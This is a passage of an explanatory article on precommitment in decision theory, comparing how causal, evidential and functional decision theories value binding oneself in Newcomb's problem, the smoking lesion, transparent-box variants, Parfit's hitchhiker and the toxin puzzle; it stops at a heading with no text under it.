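# Precommitment as common ground among rival decision theories

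## Newcomb's problem, the three theories and the idea of binding oneself

Precommitment, or binding, is an act that fixes what an agent will do later, leaving her no decision to make then. It matters to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, because in some problems somebody predicts an agent's choice and acts on the prediction before she chooses. Causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) give conflicting advice in these problems, but much of the conflict disappears if the agent can bind herself early enough. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

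### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Some time ago, a predictor forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box and left the box empty if it expected her to two-box. Such forecasts have been right 99% of the time. The predictor has gone, nobody will touch the boxes before she chooses, and she knows all of this.

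| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The 99% figure comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the paper that sets out FDT. Nozick gave no percentage. In the passage Wedgwood quotes in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Nozick asks the reader to imagine a being that inspires "enormous confidence" and has never, so far as anyone knows, made a wrong forecast. After his 1969 discussion, Nozick returned to the puzzle in 1974 and in a 1993 book, according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008).

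In either column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Decision theorists therefore say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it is better whatever the predictor did. But a two-boxer will almost certainly be in the right-hand column, and a one-boxer in the left-hand one. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about which of these facts should guide the choice.

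### Three ways to value a choice

All three theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility. She lists the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the value of each by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes this as a single formula with a gap in it. In a slightly simplified form it is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o : a) × U(o)

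Here *a* is an act, *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, and U(o) is how much the agent values *o*. P(o : a) is the probability of *o* on the supposition that she does *a*, and the theories differ over what sort of supposition that should be. For simplicity, let utility equal dollars.

**Evidential decision theory** fills the gap with ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

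The agent adds "I do *a*" to her beliefs, as if she had just learned it, and sees how good the news is. The rule is to choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. If she learned that she was going to one-box, she would be 99% confident of a full box. If she learned that she was going to two-box, she would be 99% confident of an empty one. So:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

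Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The result holds even if the predictor is far from perfect. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* does the same calculation for a predictor the agent believes is 95% accurate, and gets an expected £950,000 for one-boxing and £51,000 for two-boxing. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%.

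An agent who is already certain that she will two-box cannot calculate a probability conditional on one-boxing, because she gives one-boxing a probability of zero. Some philosophers have also added conditions to EDT that lead it to two-box, but "EDT" without qualification normally means the plain version, whose followers take one box.

**Causal decision theory** uses the probability that the act would bring the outcome about:

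EU(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) × U(o)

The symbol □→ stands for a "would" conditional: if I were to do *a*, *o* would result. In the history given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested this repair in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published it in 1978. Lewis's own version, from 1981, makes the arithmetic easier. The agent lists the ways the world might be that she has no power to influence, calls each of them *K*, and weights them by their plain, unconditional probabilities:

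EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a)

In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is either full or empty, and *p* is the probability that it is full.

One-boxing: $1,000,000 × p

Two-boxing: $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

Two-boxing yields exactly $1,000 more in expectation than one-boxing for every value of *p*. The predictor's accuracy may affect which value of *p* the agent should believe, but it does not otherwise enter the calculation.

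The textbook chapter uses an example to show the appeal of taking both boxes. Suppose the agent has a friend who helped to pack the boxes, knows what is inside, and has agreed to signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows what someone fully informed and on their side would advise, without waiting for the signal or even having such a friend. Wedgwood rejects CDT for other reasons but thinks it is right about this case: "Leaving money on the table is just foolish."

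One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with $1,000,000 and nearly everyone who took two left with $1,000. Causal decision theorists accept this but deny that it shows the one-boxers chose well. They say the rich one-boxers had better options, $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and took the worse one, while the poor two-boxers had $0 or $1,000 and took the better one. They also expect to leave with only $1,000 themselves, because a competent predictor can follow the argument for two-boxing as easily as anyone else can.

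**Functional decision theory** is much younger. An agent following it chooses the output of its decision procedure that is best given that predictors and copies may run or model the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with calculators. If 6288 + 1048 is entered into two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe and one displays 7336, the other almost certainly will too. Neither display causes the other, and the machines may differ completely in design. They agree because they are computing the same sum.

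On this view the agent and the predictor are like the two calculators. To forecast her choice reliably, the predictor needs an accurate model of how she decides, one that gives the same answer she will. When a CDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she holds the forecast fixed and changes only her own action. An FDT agent thinks this is like imagining that one calculator shows 7336 while the other, also in working order, shows something else. She instead imagines that her decision procedure outputs "take both" and that the predictor's model of the procedure gave the same output earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from plain correlation. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are correlated, but swapping one for a green one would not change the colour of the other.

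The formula borrows the *do* operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To "do" something to a variable in a model is to set its value by hand, recalculate whatever depends on it, and leave the rest alone:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(o)

P is the agent's probabilities, x is what she has observed, and G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision procedure when it runs on those inputs. CDT has the same form, with do(act = a) in place of the longer expression. The two theories differ in which variable the agent sets. In CDT she sets the physical act, and no arrow runs from the act to the contents of the box. In FDT she sets the output of the procedure, and arrows run from it to both her act and the forecast. Setting the output to "one-box" makes a full box 99% likely, and setting it to "two-box" makes it 1% likely. The expected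 payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, so she takes one box. EDT gives the same figures, but here she reaches them by asking what depends on her decision rather than what her decision would be evidence for.

The formula depends on having the right graph, and this is FDT's weak point. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares had no comparable method for arrows that start from the output of a computation, and they described finding one as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. The supposition itself is also odd. If a procedure in fact outputs "one-box" on a given input, asking what would follow if it had output "two-box" is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. FDT shares this difficulty with the rest of the logical decision theory (LDT) family, which consists of theories that treat a choice as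 settling the output of a computation wherever it is run or modelled.

The three theories agree about most everyday decisions. Studying for an exam correlates with passing because it helps cause the pass, so all three formulas give the same total. The theories can disagree when something correlates with the act without being an effect of it. This can happen even without a predictor with uncanny powers. Suppose two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs in the table above, with "the twin cooperates" in place of "the opaque box is full". A CDT agent defects because her act has no influence on her twin, while EDT and FDT agents cooperate.

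### The smoking lesion

So far EDT and FDT have recommended the same choices. They differ in the smoking lesion problem, where the correlation comes from a common cause rather than a predictor. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion of the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, against 1% of everyone else. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. An EDT agent abstains, since smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, since abstaining would not prevent cancer. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so her chance of cancer stays the same when she imagines her decision procedure giving a different output. Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by creating a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the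 desire already has the evidence, smoking adds nothing to it, and EDT lets her smoke.

### Binding, the cut-off and the order of events

Meacham distinguishes two senses of binding oneself that are easily confused. In the first, the agent has an extra option at an earlier point, which takes her straight to the result of some plan and skips the choices in between. In the second, binding is willpower, the ability to make a plan and stick to it when the moment comes.

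Willpower does not help an agent who strictly follows one of these theories. Suppose a strong-willed CDT agent plans to take one box. When she reaches the boxes she still has a choice, and CDT still rates two-boxing $1,000 higher, so she can keep to her plan only by abandoning CDT. The extra option removes that choice. If she has already sent someone to collect the opaque box, with orders she cannot cancel, she has no decision left to make at the boxes. In what follows, "binding" refers to this extra option.

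Binding oneself also differs from cultivating a disposition to one-box, a gentler kind of preparation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The disposition leads the predictor to expect one-boxing and later leads the person to one-box, but the person still chooses freely. A causal decision theorist can therefore hold that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. The theorist cannot split the verdict this way for someone who has bound herself, because she has no later choice to make.

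When the agent binds herself matters as much as how. The *cut-off* is the moment when the predictor has gathered all the information its prediction will use, which may come before the boxes are filled. In the textbook chapter's version, the predictor scans the agent's brain the night before she chooses. That scan is the cut-off, even if the predictor doesn't fill the boxes until morning. Anything she does after the scan comes too late to influence what goes into the opaque box. Before the scan, binding herself to one-box can still help cause that box to be full, so even a causal decision theorist has reason to do it.

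| Stage | What happens | Can the agent still influence the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the problem | She finds out about the boxes and the predictor | Yes, if this comes before the cut-off |
| Possible binding | She may fix her later choice in advance | Yes, if this comes before the cut-off |
| Cut-off | The predictor gathers the last of its information | Not from this point on |
| Filling of the boxes | The predictor puts in the million or leaves the opaque box empty | No |
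| Seeing the contents | In some variants she looks inside before choosing | No |
| Choice | She takes one box or both, unless she has bound herself | No |

"Influence" in the last column means causal influence. An FDT agent would add that the forecast depends on her decision procedure at every stage, including the last.

In Gary Drescher's variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees their contents before choosing. The predictor puts in the million only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. If she does see two full boxes, EDT now recommends taking both, as CDT does, because she already knows about the million and the only thing left to learn is whether she also gets the $1,000. FDT still recommends taking only the box with the million. An agent who chooses this way is called *updateless* because she acts on the policy that looked best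 before she made certain observations, even after making them.

The first two stages can also come after the cut-off, and in the usual version of Newcomb's problem the first one does. In the textbook chapter, the agent knows nothing about the boxes on the night of the scan. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise introduce the agent after the predictor has made its forecast and left. By the time she hears about the million, binding herself can no longer help put it there. If she had heard a day earlier, before the scan, her first decision would have been whether to bind herself.

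## Why the rival theories agree on committing before the prediction

Two-boxers have a standard reply to the one-boxers who leave with a million. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, said that if a skilled predictor richly rewards the people it expects to be irrational, then irrational people will do well. Lewis quoted them with approval in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), and added that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to get a million, because when they chose "there were no millions to be had". Lewis's point is reasonable at the boxes, but it isn't true the day before the scan. An agent who knows what is coming and can bind herself before the cut-off does have a choice about the million, because she can help to cause it in the ordinary way.

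### What early binding is worth

Suppose a CDT agent hears about the boxes the day before the scan. Somebody offers her a device that will irreversibly commit her to taking only the opaque box. She can use the device or leave her choice open.

If she uses it, the predictor will scan a person who is certain to one-box. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, assumes that such a person is as easy to forecast as an undecided one, so the usual 99% applies:

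Bound to one-box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

If she stays free, she will arrive at the boxes as a CDT agent and take both. She knows this about herself, and the predictor will very probably foresee it:

Free: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The device is worth the difference, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it, even though the predictor will be wrong 1% of the time and she will then get an empty box after paying for the device. Yudkowsky writes that "all decision theories agree" that binding oneself is rational here.

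An EDT agent standing at the boxes gets the same two figures, and this is no coincidence. At the boxes, the evidential and causal probabilities differ because one-boxing is evidence about the contents without affecting them. Before the cut-off, using the device is evidence of a full box only because it helps to fill the box, so both probabilities are 99%:

P(full | bind) = P(bind □→ full) = 0.99

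An FDT agent agrees, since Yudkowsky and Soares count ordinary causal dependence as a special case of the dependence their theory tracks.

The puzzle therefore works only if the agent deliberates after the prediction. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) makes this explicit by giving people ample time to deliberate after the predictor has set up the boxes. If they deliberated earlier, their thinking might causally influence the prediction, and then EDT and CDT might not conflict.

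The predictor doesn't have to be especially good. If it is right with probability R, whichever way people choose, the same subtraction gives:

Value of the device to a CDT agent = (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Committing to one-box is worth $799,000 at 90% accuracy and $399,000 at 70%. Its value reaches zero at 50.05%, the same accuracy at which an unbound EDT agent stops one-boxing. Nozick, in a passage that Neal quotes, presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Even if he was right, a CDT agent who heard about that predictor before it made its prediction should still pay up to $199,000 to bind herself to one-boxing.

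### Burgess's two stages

In *The Newcomb problem* (2004), the philosopher Simon Burgess made this difference in timing part of a full solution to the puzzle. He treats the puzzle as a common cause problem, in which the same earlier facts about the agent cause both the forecast and the choice. He argues that before the cut-off, the agent can influence whether the million goes into the box, and to make that as likely as possible she needs to commit herself to one-boxing. After the cut-off she can no longer influence this, and the rational option is to take both boxes.

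One-boxers will reject the second half of this, citing the expected outcomes of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Burgess replies that these are "conditional evidence expected outcomes" rather than conventional ones, because each rests on evidence that the agent would have only if she took that option. While she is deciding, that evidence is hypothetical, and her actual evidence is the same for both options. If it leaves her thinking that the box is as likely to be full as empty, one-boxing has an expected outcome of $500,000 and two-boxing has one of $501,000. Two-boxing keeps this $1,000 advantage whatever probability she assigns to the box being full.

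Pointing out that the evidence is hypothetical is unlikely to convert an evidential decision theorist. Evidential decision theory judges each act on the supposition that one has performed it, so the objection only describes the theory. But she can still accept Burgess's advice for the day before the choice, even if she rejects his advice for the day itself.

Burgess's two recommendations are odd in combination, because an agent who followed both would commit herself to one-boxing on Monday and wish on Tuesday that she hadn't. But both have the same motive, since committing gets her more money on Monday and she would get more on Tuesday by taking the extra box. The best outcome, $1,001,000, goes to someone whom the predictor expects to one-box but who takes both boxes.

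Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, points out that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. He compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle, in which a rich eccentric will pay a fortune to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day. The money arrives before the time for drinking, so drinking only makes you ill, and anyone who sees this in advance will have trouble forming the intention. A CDT agent who merely intends to one-box is in the same position. She can foresee that she will drop the intention once the scan is over, and so can a good predictor. To follow Burgess's advice for Monday, she needs to make a commitment that she can't undo on Tuesday.

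In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz compares someone bound in this way to an automaton. Schwarz doubts that anyone can rationally decide to one-box, but calls it "uncontroversial" that someone who can commit herself before the prediction should do so. There is a separate dispute over whether the need for such a device among CDT's followers counts against the theory.

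### What the agreement depends on

The theories agree only if the agent foresees the problem, she can bind herself, and the predictor detects that she has done so.

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns about the boxes only after the prediction has been made. Schwarz reports that undergraduates often defend one-boxing by saying that a commitment to it would make the million likely. That argument is good for someone who hears about the boxes before the prediction, but much weaker for someone who hears about them afterwards. The agent could have committed to one-boxing years ago just in case, but then she would also have had to consider the chance of meeting a predictor who rewards two-boxers.

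CDT and EDT can also disagree about a commitment made decades before the choice, if the prediction is based on something settled even earlier. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a predictor that works from the agent's genes, so nothing she commits to after her birth has any causal effect on the prediction. A CDT agent would turn down a bond to one-box at any point in her life, because it could only cost her $1,000. An EDT agent might still welcome the bond as good news about her genes.

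Ordinary resolve isn't enough to bind a CDT agent, because she would go back on it. Yudkowsky imagines that humans in a world full of chocolate-chip cookies have evolved the ability to make resolutions that they then carry out automatically, with no chance to reconsider. People without that ability need a contract, a machine or a reliable friend to bind them.

Detection is easy to overlook because the standard predictor seems to notice everything. Yudkowsky discusses a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen that shows why detection matters. The first player, Row, can trust the second player, Column, or play safe. Column can then hold back or grab.

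| | Column holds back | Column grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | Row 4, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 4 |
| Row plays safe | Row 3, Column 1 | Row 2, Column 2 |

Column does better by grabbing no matter what Row does. Row can see this and plays safe, so each gets 2. If Column could rule out grabbing in advance, Row would trust her and she would get 3, or 2.8 if committing reduced her payoff by 0.2. But this works only if Row knows about the commitment. If Column privately resolves not to grab, Row still plays safe and Column gets 1, her worst score.

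The same thing can happen with Newcomb's boxes. Suppose there is a probability *d* that the predictor notices the device. If it does, it forecasts one-boxing with its usual reliability. If it doesn't, it takes her for an ordinary CDT agent and almost certainly leaves the box empty. The sum then becomes:

Value of the device to a CDT agent = $980,000 × d − $1,000

If nobody notices the device, its only effect is to make her leave $1,000 behind. But if it is free, she should use it as long as the predictor has a better than 1 in 980 chance of spotting it.

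Some predictors would have no chance of detecting a private commitment. Neal argues that a predictor using present-day methods could do usefully better than guessing by sorting people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and forecasting whatever most people in a category do. Signing a bond in private doesn't change a person's education or blood pressure. To influence the prediction, the signer would need to know which facts the predictor uses, and Neal points out that the predictor may benefit from keeping its categories secret.

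### When both boxes are transparent

So far the EDT agent has had no use for a binding device. She one-boxes anyway, the predictor expects her to, and her expected payoff is $990,000 with or without the device. The device becomes useful to her if she can see the money before she chooses.

In one early version, which Neal traces to Gibbard and Harper, the agent opens the opaque box, takes whatever is in it, and only then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Writers now usually make both boxes transparent. In both versions, the predictor's rule has to be specified carefully. Suppose the predictor simply puts in the million if it expects her to one-box. If she is a contrarian, who takes both boxes when she sees the million and only one when she doesn't, every forecast about her is wrong, and the predictor can't be called reliable. A conformist, who takes one box when she sees the million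 and both when she doesn't, causes the opposite problem, because any forecast about her comes true.

Meacham avoids the contradiction by excluding agents who would falsify the forecast. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, prefer Drescher's rule, in which the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do *on seeing the million*. The contrarian would then take both boxes, so the predictor leaves one empty, and nothing she does on seeing the empty box can make the forecast wrong.

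CDT and EDT agents both take the extra $1,000 when they see the million, but very few of them ever get the chance. The predictor knows what they would do, so 99% of the time they see an empty box and collect $1,000:

Free: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The bond that suits this version is a conditional one. The agent must leave the $1,000 if the million is there, and can do as she likes if it isn't:

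Bound: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

MacDermott and colleagues give these two figures and conclude that CDT and EDT agents would both take the bond. The extra $10, compared with the opaque version, comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs. In those cases, the agent can now see that the box is empty, so she takes the $1,000.

The EDT agent wants the bond because, before the cut-off, she doesn't know what the box will hold, and binding herself is excellent news about it. Once she has seen the contents, nothing she does can be news about them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would also pay for a blindfold, which would in effect turn the problem back into the opaque version that she handles well.

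An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 without a bond, so it already expects $990,010. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes such an agent as acting as if the predictor could see its decision process as clearly as a public promise. The agent does whatever it would have liked to commit to beforehand, at no extra cost and without needing the opportunity to commit.

| | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT agent |
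|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque version, free | Takes both: $11,000 | Takes one: $990,000 | Takes one: $990,000 |
| Opaque version, bound early | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Most she would pay for the device | $979,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Transparent version, free | Takes both: $11,000 | Takes both: $11,000 | Leaves the $1,000: $990,010 |
| Transparent version, bound early | $990,010 | $990,010 | $990,010 |
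| Most she would pay for the device | $979,010 | $979,010 | $0 |

The theories agree in the rows for bound agents. If the device is free, none of the three agents has a reason to refuse it, and all of them then take one box. They differ over how much the device is worth. An EDT agent would pay almost a million dollars for it in the transparent version but nothing in the opaque one.

Many people find it silly to leave $1,000 in plain view, even for an agent who has bound herself to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a choice with the same structure can look quite sensible in Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent would see any reason to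 pay once in the city, so neither can honestly say that she will, and the driver almost always leaves them behind.

If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, adding $1,001,000 to every outcome gives the same payoffs as the transparent boxes: $1,000 if the driver leaves her, $1,000,000 if she rides and pays, and $1,001,000 if she rides and doesn't pay. A bond to pay the driver is therefore also worth $979,010, and few people would think it strange to want one.

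### A bond to one-box and a bond not to smoke

In 1969 Nozick asked one-boxers why they refuse the dominant option in Newcomb's problem but choose it in cases where a gene or a lesion causes both a habit and a disease. Gibbard and Harper thought the two kinds of problem had the same structure. Yudkowsky looks for a difference in what an agent would bind herself to do in advance.

In the version that he and Soares later gave, a CDT agent receives two offers. One is a bond to take only the opaque box, which comes into force before the prediction. The other is a bond not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which comes into force before any cancer has spread. She leaps at the one-box bond, for the reasons above. The no-smoking bond does nothing for her health. Call her chance of cancer *c*, which depends on the lesion and which no bond can alter:

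Bound not to smoke: (1 − c) × $1,000,000

Free: (1 − c) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

She would pay up to $979,000 for the one-box bond and up to $1,000 to avoid the no-smoking bond. An FDT agent would refuse the no-smoking bond for the same reason.

Yudkowsky infers that the two problems differ in structure even from a CDT agent's point of view. This is correct, but the difference may not be the one an FDT agent needs. She treats predictors differently from lesions because a predictor models her reasoning and a lesion doesn't. The two bond offers instead distinguish causes the agent can still influence from causes she can't. A predictor that reads her genes is, like the lesion, a cause she can't influence, so a CDT agent would refuse both bonds. A two-boxer can add that after the cut-off the agent can't influence any predictor.

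An EDT agent's view of the no-smoking bond depends on whether her choice to sign it is correlated with the lesion. Yudkowsky constructs a case, Newcomb's Soda, in which an early commitment has no such correlation. In a clinical trial, an agent will shortly drink either a chocolate or a vanilla soda, assigned at random. Each soda gives people an unconscious desire for ice cream of the same flavour. After drinking it, she picks an ice cream and gets $1,000 if she picks vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda later receives $1,000,000. In earlier trials, 90% of those who picked each flavour of ice cream had drunk the matching soda.

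At the freezer, an EDT agent reasons that picking chocolate is excellent news about which soda she drank:

Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

If she can bind herself before she drinks anything, the news disappears. Her choice to sign can't be evidence about a soda that chance hasn't yet assigned to her, so she has an even chance of the million either way:

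Bound to chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

Bound to vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

So the EDT agent commits in advance to vanilla, which a CDT agent would pick without any commitment. This reverses their roles in Newcomb's problem, because the EDT agent now needs a device to constrain her later choice, although the device is worth only $1,000 to her.

Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's. Three said they would one-box and eat vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. The fourth chose both boxes and vanilla. The sample is small, but three of the four chose a combination that neither an EDT agent nor a CDT agent would choose on the spot, and that both would arrange in advance if they could.

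If the agent already has the lesion, she can't commit early enough to be sure of escaping the correlation. People with the lesion love smoking and are presumably less willing to give it up, so an EDT agent may treat her readiness to sign a pledge not to smoke as evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. If she has already noticed how much she wants to smoke, the tickle defence applies. Signing then gives her no new evidence about the lesion, so she refuses.

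Neal describes a lesion that blocks this way out. Everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, and interviewers find no difference in belief or desire between smokers and abstainers. The lesion makes people more likely to use a decision rule, such as CDT, that leads them to smoke, so they have no telltale desire to notice. The philosophers Ellery Eells and Arif Ahmed had considered this possibility and dismissed it, Eells because he thought a common cause can't affect which rule a *rational* person uses. Neal answers that people who are trying to be rational still make mistakes, as one side must have done in the long argument over Newcomb's problem. He admits that his story is implausible, but the ordinary smoking lesion is implausible too.

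In Neal's story, the same rule governs whether a person smokes and whether she signs a no-smoking bond, so signing is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. An EDT agent therefore has reason to sign, while a CDT agent refuses. Making the offer a year earlier wouldn't make them agree unless the lesion had not yet begun to affect the person's reasoning. Early binding is sure to make EDT and CDT agree only when the choice to bind gives no evidence about the hidden facts beyond its causal effect on them. A bond that the predictor will detect meets this condition, since it is evidence of a full box only by helping to fill it. A bond signed before the sodas are handed out also meets it, because it is no evidence about the soda.

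### Choosing without settling the dispute

Someone who hears about the boxes tonight, with the scan due in the morning, is unlikely to work out by then which theory is right. If a device that binds her to one-box costs nothing, she can accept it without deciding how much confidence each theory deserves. A CDT agent thinks being bound is far better than staying unbound, and EDT and FDT agents think the two are equally good. She can also accept the conditional bond in the transparent version, where CDT and EDT agents prefer to be bound and only the FDT agent is indifferent.

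If the device has a price, it may look as if she must choose a theory after all, since the table runs from $0 to $979,000. But those figures are for committed followers, who know what they would do at the boxes. The EDT and FDT agents pay nothing in the opaque version because they are sure they would one-box anyway. A person who can't decide between the theories has no such assurance. Let *t* be the probability that she would end up taking both boxes, and assume that the predictor can foresee which way she will go. If she stays free, she can expect $11,000 with probability *t* and $990,000 otherwise, so:

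Value of the device to her = $979,000 × t

All three theories give this same answer before the cut-off. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will accept the argument for two-boxing at the last moment, she should pay up to $97,900, even if she is fairly confident that EDT or FDT is right. She only needs to forecast her own behaviour, which is easier than working out which decision theory is correct.

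Someone torn between the theories has to choose between them to decide whether to sign the no-smoking bond. A CDT or FDT agent who signs gives up $1,000 for nothing, while an EDT agent who faces Neal's lesion would regard signing as the best news she could hope for.

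## Whether needing to bind oneself counts against a theory

A CDT agent who learns about the boxes before the prediction is made would pay up to $979,000 for a device that makes her leave the $1,000 behind. Anyone can leave it behind for free, so one-boxers may reasonably ask what is wrong with a theory whose followers need a device to do it. Some philosophers answer that a rational person needs no device, because having made a good plan is reason enough to carry it out. Others answer that she does need one, but that this is her misfortune rather than a fault in her theory.

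### Whether resolve is enough

The usual test of the first answer is the toxin puzzle, which Burgess compared with Newcomb's problem. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) gives the agent nothing to rely on but her own resolve. A billionaire offers her $1,000,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make her ill for a day. A brain scanner will check whether she has the intention. She would gladly accept the illness for the money. But she can keep the money without drinking, and if she expects not to drink, she doesn't now intend to.

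Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink. This would work, and would leave her ill and rich. But her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids hitmen, hypnotists and similar tricks. As midnight approaches, the mother grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink it.

Kavka doubts that muttering can succeed. He thinks an intention rests on reasons for the intended act, and the million dollars gives her a reason to *intend* to drink but no reason to drink. He sees a parallel with belief, which is constrained by evidence, so people can't believe something just because believing it would benefit them.

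Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, discusses arguably the most popular reply. This reply grants that nobody can intend to do what she thinks irrational, but denies that drinking would be irrational. By the afternoon the agent has no forward-looking reason to drink, meaning a reason that depends on what drinking would bring about. She may still have a backward-looking reason, like the kind a promise gives, because it was rational to form the intention last night and everything has turned out as she expected. If that reason is good enough, she can foresee at midnight that she will have it, so she can form the intention and win the money.

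David Gauthier defended this reply by comparing whole courses of action. Intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it brings a million dollars and a day of pain, while doing neither brings nothing. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, restates Gauthier's general theory, *constrained maximisation*, as the view that an agent should do whatever belongs to the plan that maximised expected utility at some earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, this means one-boxing if the earlier time is before the cut-off and two-boxing if it is after. Greene objects that Gauthier doesn't specify the time. By 1993, Gauthier had retreated to the view that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed herself to it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because being rich and ill for a day is better than being neither.

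Levy thinks Gauthier's argument fails because only the intention wins the money, and a reason to form the intention needn't be a reason to drink. Comparing whole courses of action also leaves room for what Levy calls rational irrationality, where it may be in the agent's interest tonight to become someone who will act irrationally tomorrow.

Edward McClennen's version of the idea is *resolute choice*. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, explains it with a decision tree. An agent can take outcome B now, or move on to a second choice between A and C. At present she ranks A first, B second and C last, but when only A and C remain she will choose C. A *myopic* agent passes up B, planning to take A, but changes her mind and ends up with C. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and settles for B. A *resolute* agent makes the same plan as the myopic agent but follows through and takes A. She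 rejects *separability*, the requirement to treat each later choice as a new problem. A CDT agent facing the boxes accepts separability, and so gives no weight to what she planned yesterday.

McClennen takes the resolute agent's success to show that her way of choosing is the rational one. Verbeek counters with an objection from the philosopher David Velleman. Success may be a sensible test for an act or a plan, but people have to discover the correct method of choosing and can't simply pick the one that gets the best results. Anyone who selects a method for its results is already using some method of choice, and the dispute is about which method is rational.

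A later argument for one-boxing relies less on payoffs. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, point out that a golfer's follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, yet a golfer who means to stop at impact will hit bad shots, because the two halves of a swing aren't independent. They think a rational person's states of mind are connected over time in a similar way, so that her interview with the predictor and her later choice form a single process. The comparison suits someone who can't stop halfway, but a person facing the two boxes can still take the second one, and two-boxers will say that she should if she can.

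Even if resolve works, it has the same limit as a device. Greene notes that McClennen's agent takes both boxes if nobody warned her of the prediction, since she then has no resolution to keep. Resolve also doesn't help someone who wants to keep following CDT or EDT, since she would have to abandon her theory to carry out a plan that conflicts with it.

Meacham distinguished willpower from binding, which he treated as an extra option. He starts with the tree of choices that the agent faces. At every point in the tree, he adds one new option for each complete strategy, and that option leads straight to the outcome the strategy would have reached. CDT or EDT can recommend one of these options at the time, so an agent can take it and do better without departing from the theory.

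### Satan's Apple

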